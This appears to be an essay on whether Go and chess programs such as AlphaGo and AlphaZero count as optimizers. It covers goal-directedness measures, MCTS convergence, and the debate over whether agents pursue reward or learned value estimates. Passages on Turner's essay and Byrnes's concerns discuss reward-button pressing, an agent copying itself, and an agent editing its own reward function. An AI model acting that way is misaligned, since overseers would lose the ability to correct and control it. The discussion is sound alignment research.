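Dennett saw that an observer can't reliably predict a computer's moves by taking the intentional stance if the observer is worse than the computer at finding good moves. Every human is now worse than the best Go and chess programs, so it isn't obvious what a human observer can still predict about them by taking that stance.

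The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this puzzle in *Belief in Intelligence*, using the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov as an example. A weak player who tries to guess Kasparov's next move can only pick the move that looks best to him, and he would make the same guess for an ordinary grandmaster in the same position. His belief that Kasparov is stronger therefore leads him to predict that Kasparov will win, but doesn't change which moves he predicts.

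The move forecasts don't contain this knowledge about the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes this point with Deep Blue, and made-up numbers show why it holds. Suppose an observer assigns probabilities to Deep Blue's moves, and in each of 40 positions he gives a total of 10 percent to moves that are losing blunders, because he can't tell that they are. A program that drew its moves at random from his forecasts would get through all 40 positions without a blunder only about 1.5 percent of the time. Yet he confidently expects the real Deep Blue to win, because he knows that its moves depend on which ones are good, even where he can't tell which those are.

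A commenter under *Belief in Intelligence* contrasts Kasparov with a pinball machine. Someone who knows the odds of the ball bouncing left or right at each pin knows everything there is to know about where it will end up. To predict how Kasparov's game will end, they also need to know that he is trying to win.

Yudkowsky (2016) applied the idea to AlphaGo during its match with Lee Sedol. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, he recalls that people used to explain early chess programs psychologically, for example by saying that a program liked to move its queen. These explanations stopped working as the programs improved. He asks the reader to imagine a time machine that checks the future and returns a move that will lead to a win. A human should make the same forecast for a strong chess program's next move as for the time machine's. The program will not play as well as the time machine,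 but the human cannot say in advance how its moves will differ. If they could, they would know of an exploitable flaw in the program.

He compares this to share prices, which often turn out to have been wrong, though an ordinary investor can't tell beforehand whether they are too high or too low. If a professional thinks move X is best and the program plays Y, the most likely explanation is that the professional has misjudged X or Y. The observer can therefore predict that the program will do at least as well as the best plan the observer can find, but not which plan it will use.

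The argument depends on the program having no weaknesses that a human can see, and AlphaGo did not fully meet that condition. Yudkowsky wrote the essay after the second game and posted it during the third. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game with some strange moves, he added a note that this partly invalidated what he had written. He now called the program "superhuman with bugs" and thought its tendency to play close games might come from the Monte Carlo algorithm rather than from superior judgement, which is an explanation from the design stance. He maintained that the original argument held for chess, where programs had been far beyond human players for years.

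### Playing to win, whatever the margin

Knowing a program's goal can help us predict its style of play even when we can't predict its next move. In Go, the player with more points wins, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on wins and losses, not on margins. The table gives invented numbers for a program choosing between two moves, first when it is ahead and then when it is behind.

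| Position | Move | Chance of winning | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Solid: win or lose by 3 points | 95% | +2.7 |
| Ahead | Ambitious: win by 20 or lose by 15 | 80% | +13 |
| Behind | Solid: win or lose by 3 points | 5% | −2.7 |
| Behind | Gamble: win by 5 or lose by 40 | 20% | −31 |

A program that maximises its chance of winning plays solid moves when it is ahead and gambles when it is behind, while one that maximises its average margin does the opposite in both cases. People who have studied AlphaGo's games report the first pattern, with thick, safe moves when it was leading, all-or-nothing moves when it was losing, and its most inventive play when the game was close. Yudkowsky suspected that this was also why professionals misread the early games against Lee, since they judged the position by visible territory and AlphaGo was not trying to build a visible lead.

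The same pattern has led to a different conclusion, that prospect theory explains AlphaGo better than expected utility theory does. Expected utility theory describes an agent that gives each outcome a number and maximises the average. Prospect theory is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. AlphaGo's play looks a lot like this if the outcomes are points on the board and the reference point is an even score.

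However, the two theories disagree because outcomes are measured in points. If the only outcomes are a win and a loss, the same move is best under both theories in every position, because a higher chance of winning is always better under both. A utility function that jumps from −1 to +1 at an even score is also an extreme case of the S-shaped curve that prospect theory uses. So whether an observer finds a human-like bias or an ordinary maximiser depends on whether they assume that AlphaGo cares about points or about winning.

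A choice between two certain wins, one by half a point and the other by 20, could separate the two readings. Prospect theory applied to points predicts that AlphaGo would take the larger win, whereas a program that only maximises its chance of winning would be indifferent. AlphaGo apparently did not favour larger margins, as Yudkowsky stressed, and this fits the second reading better, as does the way DeepMind trained it. The training is evidence from the design stance, though, and the games alone would leave more room for doubt.

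### Systems that return to a target

A related definition uses a physical test instead of a forecaster. It applies to a whole system, such as a Go program together with the board and the opponent. The system is an optimizing system if it tends to reach a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, and still does so when disturbed along the way.

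A program that uses gradient descent to find the square root of two passes this test. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it is running, the next steps will bring the estimate back towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer if someone overwrote one of their variables. A team of builders also passes, because they will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. So does a tree, which keeps growing after it loses a branch. Moving billiard balls do not pass, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest.

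This definition deals with both of Filan's counterexamples from the previous section. A bottle cap doesn't meet it because a water molecule already outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. In the liver example, the system that moves towards a higher bank balance is the whole person together with the economy, and the definition doesn't require anyone to identify which organ does the optimising.

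In Go, the target states are finished games that AlphaZero has won, and the opponent's moves are the disturbances. Different replies lead to very different games, but AlphaZero wins most of them. A ball rolling down into a valley also passes the test, but only weakly. A low barrier would stop the ball, whereas a robot assigned to move the ball to the bottom would lift it over. The predictive view separates the ball from AlphaZero more sharply. On a rugged mountain, a ball gets stuck in the first deep pit, so anyone who assumed it was looking for the quickest way down would predict its path badly.

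The physical test also gives odd results. A metal bar tends towards an even temperature from almost any starting state, so it seems to count as an optimizing system. Conversely, a program that finds a minimum by solving an equation in one step has no intermediate estimate to disturb, though it seems natural to call it an optimizer. The result can also depend on which variables an observer includes in the description, although the definition was meant to leave the forecaster out. Suppose a system has a thousand irrelevant variables that it always resets to zero. Including them makes the basin of attraction much larger without enlarging the target set.

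### A measure of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. They compare two predictions of a system's behaviour, one assuming that it pursues a given goal with some degree of competence and the other that it acts at random. The system's goal-directedness is how much more accurate the first prediction is than the second.

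The first forecast needs a model of an imperfect agent. For each level of success that an agent could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches it, so that the model assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision this gives a soft maximiser, which favours better actions without always choosing the best one:

probability of action d = exp(β · U(d)) / Σ exp(β · U(d′))

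Here U(d) is the expected utility of action d, and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β sets how closely the agent follows the goal. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. With k available actions, the measure, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log(probability of the action taken) − log(1/k)]

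For a series of decisions, the terms are added up and U includes the utility that the agent can expect later.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right and finds cheese on one side. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The soft maximiser that fits it best also does so 80 percent of the time, which requires β = log 2, or about 0.69. The average log probability of the mouse's actions under this model is

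0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.50

A random forecast gives log(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. Read as evidence, the score means that 20 runs by the 80 percent mouse would typically favour the cheese hypothesis over the random one by about 47 to 1.

Doubling every utility does not change the score, because halving β cancels the change. A system scores zero for any goal that its actions can't affect. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.19, because a negative β predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a system a negative score instead.

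That matters in the three-move example from the first section, where the value function gave A 0.50, B 0.55 and C 0.70. With these values as the utilities, an agent that always plays C scores log 3, or 1.10, the maximum for three actions. The ten-simulation agent always plays A, the lowest-valued move, and also scores 1.10. An agent that always plays B scores only 0.09. On the signed version, the ten-simulation agent scores −1.10, so on this evidence it is trying to minimise its own value function, although it was in fact following its prior. Over many positions, the prior and the value function would usually agree more than they do here.

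MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world with a cliff along one edge, a goal in the corner and a wind that sometimes pushed the agent towards the cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, its score fell towards zero, as expected. In a second experiment, they measured optimal agents while enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge. Goal-directedness towards the enlarged goal fell because more policies would have reached it anyway. When the researchers searched for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed high. The agents always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted their behaviour better than the one they were optimal for.

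The same thing should happen in Go. When AlphaGo is far ahead, nearly every sensible move wins, so its choices are weak evidence that it is trying to win. Its choices are much stronger evidence in close positions where only one move wins. Calculating the score for a full game of Go is infeasible because the exact method needs the expected utility of every position that could arise.

### Whether some goal fits any behaviour

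The most common objection to identifying optimizers by their behaviour is that an observer can always invent a goal that fits. An observer could say that a rock stays where it is because it prefers to, or that a random agent is maximising a utility function that gives every outcome the same score. If everything maximises something, saying that AlphaZero does is uninformative.

In a comment thread under *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, one commenter describes an agent that moves from state A to state B, from B to C, and from C back to A, for ever. No utility function over the three states fits this behaviour, because each state would have to be better than the one before it. The post's author replies that a utility function can instead cover the agent's whole history of observations and actions, and give a high score to any history in which the agent follows its usual rule. The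 commenter answers that fitting past actions in this way predicts nothing. Both points seem right. A suitable utility function always exists if it can refer to the agent's own actions, but writing it down requires already knowing how the agent behaves.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing in advance which variables the utility function may depend on. If it can depend on the cheese but not on the mouse's movements, a mouse with some arbitrary habit will score badly. They acknowledge that this choice greatly affects the results. If the class of utility functions is flexible enough, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some function in the class rewards exactly the actions that policy takes. A system pursuing a goal that the chosen variables leave out will score too low.

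*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* instead proposes comparing the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's behaviour with the length of the shortest utility function for which that behaviour is optimal. The difference is roughly what it calls the agent's telos. A machine that made as many paperclips as possible would have a large telos, because its behaviour would be very complicated but a short program could count the paperclips. A pocket calculator has little, because its "goal" of giving the right answers is as complicated as the calculator itself. A utility function that always returns zero is very short and makes any behaviour optimal, so the definition also counts the information needed to pick out the agent's actual behaviour from everything the function would allow.

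AlphaZero's telos would be very high if its utility function needed only the rules of Go and a check for who has won, since these fit on a page or two and its weights take up many megabytes. But the definition requires exactly optimal behaviour, and AlphaZero makes mistakes. The utility function would have to account for every one of them, which could make it nearly as long as the network. Nobody can calculate these lengths in general. MEG handles mistakes better because it allows for them through β, but it treats them as random noise in which worse mistakes are rarer, whereas a program with a blind spot would make the same serious mistake every time.

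### Goals that behaviour cannot tell apart

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a more thorough attack in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, concluding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese. Wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, so looking for cheese can't be distinguished from not looking. The same is true if the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG is zero in the first case and, if the black hole is modelled in a natural way, in the second. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the maximum in these cases, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed.

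This doesn't seem very damaging. MacDermott and colleagues say their measure captures the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and add that a lack of such evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. A mouse's behaviour in a grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether the mouse likes cheese.

The problem of granularity is harder. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. Rajcic and Søgaard also give the example of a tennis player, who may want just to win a match or to win it by a certain margin. In Go, an observer can tell these two goals apart by looking at positions where they favour different moves, as in the table above. But each such test leaves other goals that favour the same moves. An observer could not have told from AlphaGo's games against Lee whether its goal was "win at Go" or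 "win at Go on a 19-by-19 board", because only a game on another board would show the difference.

MacDermott and colleagues concede much of this. Their measure covers only the situations the system meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different choice at the start leads them to different places. They suggest that changing the situation might separate true goals from ones that were merely correlated with them, and that looking inside the network could also help. Both suggestions would apply to Hubinger's maze with the green arrow, from the previous section.

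Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measure assumes a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. When two mice compete for the cheese, the best action for one depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. Go is the same kind of contest. An observer could treat the opponent as part of the environment, but then the score would depend on who the opponent was. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo probably played as if it were facing another AlphaGo, since that was how it had trained. Against a beginner, a program that truly maximised its chance of winning might set crude traps that a copy of AlphaGo would never fall for. AlphaGo wouldn't set them, so its play would look slightly less directed at winning against a beginner than against its equal.

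They are no more hopeful about finding goals by looking inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that the same goal can take many forms inside a network, so there may be nothing consistent to find. But they tested the raw weights of very simple networks, and we can infer little from the result about a program like AlphaZero, whose designers know where the value function is.

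Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits a chosen model, not a property of the system alone. Dennett would probably agree. Two people who agree on the utility function, the actions and the situations will still calculate the same number, so the score isn't arbitrary. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them.

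### From behaviour to structure

Perhaps a system that behaves as though it were planning must have some of a planner's parts. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove, for example, that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. An outsider can extract that model from the agent's choices alone.

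Their agent receives a goal as an instruction and then acts. A goal may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal up to that length, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. Under these conditions, the agent's policy determines the probability P of each transition between states with an error of at most

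√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a transition has a probability of one half and the agent fails 10 percent of the time, the bound is about 0.11 when the agent can handle 51 sub-goals and about 0.03 when it can handle 501. Agents that pursue longer goals must therefore contain more information about how their world works, even if they often fail.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which half it pursues. This is a little like asking someone to bet on whether a biased coin will land heads more than k times in 100 tosses. If they switch sides at k = 70, they must think the coin lands heads about 70 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still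 fell at about the predicted rate as they learned to handle longer goals.

A second theorem shows that the long goals are necessary, because an agent that only needs to get the next step right can be optimal without its policy containing any information about the transition probabilities.

The method also requires knowing the agent's goal. The mathematician Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that behaviour alone fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. A Go player who heads for a certain position might want to win and believe that the position is winning, or want to lose and believe that it is losing. Only further assumptions can rule out the second reading.

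The theorem doesn't apply to AlphaZero, because AlphaZero has a single goal and the rules of Go forbid repeating a position. Even if it did apply, the result would be uninteresting, since DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules as its world model. The theorem matters more for agents that can follow many different instructions and have no built-in model.

Even for those agents, having a world model does not imply searching with it. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge lookup table could list the best action for every situation and every goal. It would satisfy the theorem, and an outsider could recover the transition probabilities from it. But an agent using the table would only look up entries, because whoever filled it in would have already done the search.

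On the predictive view, the table is as much an optimizer as a planner that makes the same choices. But the two may behave differently after a change that the table's maker did not allow for. Suppose the organisers of a Go match changed the number of points that White receives for moving second, and updated the rules in AlphaZero's simulator. Its search would use the new rule to score every line of play that reached the end of the game, so late in a close game it could change its moves at once. The policy network on its own would play as it had before, and might lose by half a point.

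## Whether such an agent maximises its reward or its own value estimates

When the organisers of the imaginary Go match changed the scoring rule, AlphaZero's search applied the new rule only to lines of play that reached the end of the game. Its value network still scored every other line by the old rule. So even if AlphaZero is an optimizer, it could be maximising either the reward or the network's estimate of it. The two mostly match in ordinary play, but when the estimate is wrong, people who write about AI safety disagree about which one the agent is pursuing.

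### What Gwern, Turner and Byrnes claim

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues that AlphaZero optimises reward. If the search tree keeps growing, it eventually becomes the complete game tree, with the true result at the end of every line, and the network's errors no longer matter. On this account the network only saves time. Gwern calls it a cache, a store of earlier answers that a program can reuse instead of working them out again, and thinks it absurd to say that adding a cache changes what a function computes. As evidence, he points out that Go programs with a lead play safe, giving up territory and captures that, according to their search, they don't need to win.

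The alignment researcher Alex Turner disagrees with Gwern. He doesn't think that training a network to predict reward, and then searching with it, makes the whole system optimise reward. The system might instead pursue something that correlated with reward during training, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. Turner would accept Gwern's answer for a system whose optimisation came mostly from searching on the reward itself, but he doesn't think AlphaZero is such a system.

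Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of agents that plan with a learned value function, concludes that such an agent plans to reach states with high estimated value, because it uses those estimates while planning. AlphaZero, for example, scores imagined futures with its value function, and the real reward enters its planning only when the game is nearly over. Reward matters because it trains the value function, but the value function need not converge to the reward.

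Byrnes expects this to be even more true of future agents. The rules of Go can score any finished game, real or imagined, but he can't see how anyone would write a reward function that scores a half-formed idea for a new kind of microscope. A learned value function can easily give such an idea some score.

### Turner's essay and its scope

The dispute goes back to Turner's (2022) essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which objects to the assumption that a sufficiently capable system trained with reinforcement learning will want reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, and those were probably about rubbish and bins, not the button. Turner argues that even if the robot later worked out what the button does, it wouldn't press it, because doing so would train it to press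 buttons instead of tidying up.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. He doesn't expect reinforcement learning to produce such agents by default. Training selects for high reward, but it selects equally for anything that always accompanies high reward, such as reaching the goal.

He also considers textbook proofs that a learner converges on the policy with the most reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a value estimate for every state and repeatedly updates each one using the estimates for neighbouring states. If a drug on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, the method would eventually send the agent there to take it. But these proofs assume that the learner gets information about every state. A real agent can decline to try the drug and so never learn how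 rewarding it is.

In September 2023, Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods. These methods, which include PPO and REINFORCE, directly adjust a policy to make actions more probable if high reward followed them, and they have no world model to plan with. Gwern argues that the essay's claims therefore don't apply to planners. Turner replied that he had analysed only the model-free case but that the lesson was more general. In a footnote to the essay, he says he expects reward optimisation from AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over every computable environment, but not from tree search on a neural network's evaluations. He guesses that the key factor is how much of the computation comes from search when the agent chooses an action.

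Reviewers have mostly defended a modest version of the essay. In a review posted under *Reward is not the optimization target*, Olli Järviniemi credits it with showing that "the agent maximises reward" needs an argument and isn't true by definition. He temporarily withdrew the review, partly because he didn't know the algorithms in detail, then restored it with a clarification that reward-seeking behaviour is compatible with the essay and, in his opinion, very likely. By December 2025, Turner thought direct reward optimisation was somewhat more likely than he had in 2022, partly because language models already have a concept of reward before their reinforcement learning begins.

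### What more search guarantees

Gwern is right about the limit of unlimited search, at least for AlphaZero. The bonus for a neglected move keeps growing, so the search eventually visits every legal move that has some prior probability, then every reply, until the tree contains the whole game. After that, every simulation ends in a real result. Visits to an inferior move grow only like the square root of total visits, so its share shrinks towards zero, and the average at each position approaches the value of its best move. The network evaluates each position only once, when the search first reaches it, so its estimates make up less and less of the average.

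A general proof was harder to find. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári argued in 2006 that UCT, the standard form of Monte Carlo tree search before AlphaGo, converges on optimal play. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that the proof treats certain quantities as independent when they aren't, because what the search does lower in the tree depends on what it has already tried there. They prove convergence for a different exploration bonus. If t is the number of visits to a position and s the number of visits to one move from it, UCT's bonus is proportional to √(log t / s) and theirs to t^(1/4) / s^(1/2). AlphaGo Zero's is roughly t^(1/2) / s, which they consider similar to their own. Their proof covers environments in which each action has a definite result, and *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) cites later work that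 extends it to environments in which results are random.

With n simulations, the error in the estimated value of the current position is at most

δε₀ + O(1/√n)

Here ε₀ is the largest error in the value estimates at the leaves, and δ is a number below 1 that depends on the depth of the tree. More simulations shrink only the second term, and the first stays the same unless the tree gets deeper. With a discount γ, an error H steps ahead is multiplied by γ^H at the root. DeepMind used a discount of 0.997 for Atari games, so in the worst case 97 percent of a leaf error would still reach the root of a tree ten steps deep. DeepMind used no discount for board games, so a deeper tree doesn't reduce the error there unless the search reaches the end of the game.

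MuZero's search can't do even that, because it has no access to true results. With unlimited time, it would find the best plan according to its learned model. If the model predicts the wrong reward, more search won't reveal the error.

Convergence can also be very slow. At a rate of 1/√n, halving the error takes four times as many simulations. Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, calls this result "dispiriting" and concludes that UCT-based search still lacks theoretical support unless people treat it as a heuristic. *Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) describes a search that converges exponentially fast, but to the solution of a modified objective that adds a term to the reward.

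The worst cases are far worse than Chang's rate suggests. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a tree with two choices at each level, where going left every time earns a reward of 1. If the tree has 20 levels, turning right at the first level earns 0.95, and turning right at each later level earns 0.05 less than at the one before, so the best path looks worse the further the search follows it. The number of times the search tries a worse-looking move is only about the square root of its total visits to that position. Ignoring constants, a million simulations give the first left turn a thousand visits, the second about 30 and the third five or six.

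Coquelin and Munos calculated that a search of the 20-level tree would need more than 10^156837 simulations to find the reward of 1. They made an error in adding the exponents, but with it corrected, their reasoning still gives more than 10^200 simulations for a tree of 30 levels, which has only about a billion leaves. Apart from constants, the bonus in this calculation has the same form as the one that Shah and colleagues later proved convergent. AlphaZero's formula would also make the search impractically long if its network did not favour the left turns.

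Go may not resemble this tree, and a good policy prior is valuable because it leads the search towards moves that only look bad. But then it is the network that protects AlphaZero, rather than the convergence of the search.

Actual search budgets are tiny compared with Go's roughly 10^360 possible games. Each of AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations per move added at most one position to the tree, and there are more than 60,000 ways to play the next two moves. At move 20 of a 150-move game, a simulation would have to follow a single line for 130 moves to reach the result. In the opening and for most of the middle game, practically every value in the tree is therefore a network estimate.

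This changes near the end of a game. If five points are left and the players simply fill them in turn, there are only 120 possible orders, and the search can play out all of them. Gwern's description is accurate there, as it is in a chess position with a forced checkmate a few moves away. Only the original AlphaGo used playouts, which are simulated games played to the end, and these returned the real results of very crude play. A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), a forum thread about this dispute, mistakenly attributes playouts to AlphaZero when suggesting that it optimises a mixture of predicted and actual reward.

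AlphaZero's value network is also less reliable than a cache. An ordinary cache returns an answer that the program has already worked out, and the program does the full calculation if the answer is missing. The value network returns a number for every position, including the vast majority that no search has examined, and the program has no way to detect when the number is a bad guess. The network learned its estimates from the results of self-play, not from complete searches.

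### What more training guarantees

Gwern's second argument is that the value estimates are learned from reward, so further training should correct them wherever they lead the agent to lose. This differs from convergence by search, where a longer search can find the right move in one position without new experience, even though the network remains wrong. Training changes the network for all positions, but only while it continues and only if the error shows up in the games.

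There are some proofs here too. *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a simplified version of AlphaZero's loop, in which the agent estimates the value of its current policy from complete games and then improves the policy by looking ahead. It proves that the loop converges if the agent looks far enough ahead. Shah and colleagues prove that tree search combined with a simple learning method, which predicts the value of a new state from the most similar states it has seen, can come within any chosen error ε of the optimal value function everywhere. The number of samples grows roughly as

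1 / ε^(d+4)

where d is the number of dimensions of the state space. With two dimensions, halving the error takes about 64 times as many samples. Treating each of the 361 points on a Go board as a dimension is crude, but it would make the factor about 10^110. No method can do much better in the worst case. AlphaZero obviously did learn Go, so Go must have regularities that a neural network can exploit, but the theorem doesn't say how close a network gets.

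*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that search improves AlphaZero's policy as long as the value estimates are accurate enough. AlphaZero gets less training signal for its value estimates than for its policy, because each game provides a search result for every position but only one final result. This shortage can slow the correction of the values and of everything that depends on them.

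Gwern doesn't treat correction by training as certain. In the exchange with Turner he compared reward to a dog that sooner or later wags its tail, the learned system. But in *When is reward ever the optimization target* he allows that "the tail may successfully wag the dog indefinitely", because the outer training process may be too slow to matter or may have stopped. It has stopped for the version of AlphaZero that plays a match, whose weights don't change between moves.

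### Where the answers predict different behaviour

Changing the reward after training can separate reward from value. Suppose someone edits AlphaZero's simulator so that the player with fewer points wins, but leaves the network unchanged. A complete search would play the new game perfectly from the first move. With 1,600 simulations, the opening search uses only the network's estimates, so AlphaZero would build up a position that loses under the new rule.

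A small calculation shows when its play would change. Suppose the network gives move X a 90 percent chance of winning and move Y 20 percent, both correct under the old rule. Under the new one the true chances are 10 and 80 percent. The search's averages depend on how many simulations reach the end of the game:

| Simulations that reach the end | Average for X | Average for Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.20 |
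| A quarter | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three quarters | 0.30 | 0.65 |

The search keeps favouring X until more than half of its simulations end in a real result, and the policy prior would further delay the switch away from X. This is good evidence for Byrnes's answer during the opening and supports Gwern's for the last part of the game.

Gwern gives his own example of reward changing after training. A simple network learns by REINFORCE to choose between two levers. Only the left one gives a reward, so the network learns to pull it. If the levers swap after training ends, it still pulls left, and Gwern agrees that this network doesn't optimise reward. He then supposes that the network has a memory and receives a record of past rewards as input, and that the levers also swap during training. Training can teach this network to switch to the right lever after a few unrewarded pulls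 on the left, and the switch itself requires no change to its weights. So even a model-free method can produce a system that tracks reward. This counts against any broad reading of Turner's essay, but it doesn't support Gwern's case about AlphaZero, whose network receives the board as input and no record of rewards.

Another test is a wrongly learned value, such as when the network gives 0.9 to a type of position that is actually lost. If the opponent's winning reply is three moves away, the search will probably find it and lower the estimate. If the opponent's win takes forty moves to become clear, AlphaZero will head for the position and lose. In both cases the program's planning has worked as intended. A later section covers how opponents can exploit such errors.

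Human behaviour is a less artificial example. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, observes that many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. He holds that the brain's reward system would score the drug highly but their learned values score it badly, and "the value function wins". Some people with an addiction take medication that makes the drug less rewarding. A commenter in the 2024 thread, who had worked on the neuroscience of decision-making, thinks people do optimise reward, but badly, because they recall a few vivid outcomes and roughly average them. He expects a more capable planner to do it better. Both accounts can explain why someone refuses the drug, so the example supports Byrnes's account less than it seems to.

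Actions that the agent can't undo make it harder for training to correct the value function. Suppose an agent values staying where it is at 5 and crossing a one-way bridge at 2, when crossing is really worth 10. It stays, so it never gets the experience that would correct the estimate. If it overestimates the far side, it crosses and learns of the mistake only when it can no longer return. Byrnes worries most about plans such as the agent copying itself to another computer or editing its own reward function, because updating the value function afterwards would be too late.

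This problem hardly arises in Go. If AlphaZero makes a disastrous move, it loses one game and starts another, and the noise in self-play makes it try moves it would otherwise ignore. An agent acting in the world can't restart the world millions of times.

Gwern would answer that a planner doesn't need to experience everything. A person who is told where the cheese has moved can go straight to it, while a mouse has to find it by trial and error. Similarly, an agent with a good world model could work out what lies across the bridge. But it would also need to know how much reward it would get there, and if that knowledge comes from a learned value function, the original problem returns.

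### Which disagreements are about words

Some of the dispute disappears once people say whether they mean the training process or the trained agent. *Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) distinguishes a success metric, which a learner uses to judge how good states are, from target states, which its actions aim to bring about. It counts reward as a success metric but not usually as a target state. AlphaZero's training uses reward to improve the network, and the trained agent chooses moves to reach positions that the network rates highly. Gwern, Turner and Byrnes could all accept this description.

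The distinction doesn't settle every argument, though. Turner challenged the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio over a talk that presented trained agents as reward maximisers. A commenter suggested that Bengio had only meant the training process. Turner replied that Bengio had been describing how trained policies would behave outside training, which is a prediction that could be false.

Gwern and Turner also use "reward" differently. For Gwern, the reward in Go is the win, while Turner lists winning among the things that merely accompanied the reward signal. Turner's test is whether an agent chooses the reward or the task, but no legal move in Go gives a player +1 without a win, so the test can't be applied inside the game. It would need an agent that could reach the scoring mechanism.

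They also agree that an unlimited search on true rewards would optimise reward, as Turner's remark about AIXI shows. The remaining question, how far a particular agent is from that limit, is empirical. To test this in a Go program, an experimenter could make the simulator score wins as losses and losses as wins, leave the weights unchanged, and count how many moves before the end of the game the program's play begins to change. The disagreement between Gwern and Byrnes about future agents is also empirical. It depends on whether those agents will get enough experience to correct their values, and whether anything other than a learned estimate can score the futures they imagine.

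## How much of the choice comes from search and how much from learned habit

Gwern, Turner and Byrnes disagree about what AlphaZero maximises, but they all describe a program that searches for high scores. A sceptic could object that the search mostly examines moves to which a learned policy already gives high probability, so the policy settles much of the choice before the search compares any moves. If the moves come mainly from habit (what the policy network would do without search), "maximiser" is a misleading name for these programs.

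### AlphaGo without its policy network

The original AlphaGo is a good starting point for the sceptic because it plays far better with its policy network, which only imitates strong human players, than without it. In principle, a maximiser needs only the search and the value network. Silver and colleagues found this difference by running a tournament between versions of the program with different parts removed, each with five seconds per move on the same machine.

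| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Search | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 2416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 2177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2077 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | 1655 |
| Yes | No | No | No | 1517 |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | 1457 |

Removing the policy network from the full program lowers its rating by 813 points, more than removing the value network (474) or the rollouts (713). The direct games suggest an even larger role for habit. Without any search, the policy network won 48 percent of its games against the program that had everything except the policy network, although the gap in their ratings predicts about 4 percent. There were few of these games, and the 95 percent interval runs from 33 to 65 percent, but a network that chooses a move in a few milliseconds clearly did well against a program that searched for five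 seconds.

The versions marked "No" in the first column still had a policy. AlphaGo normally uses a simple policy, which scores moves by small local patterns of stones, to supply temporary priors until the policy network's output is ready. When Silver and colleagues removed the policy network, they kept these priors throughout the search. The test therefore compares a good policy with a crude one. No version gave every legal move the same prior, so the table doesn't show how strong search and value estimates would be by themselves.

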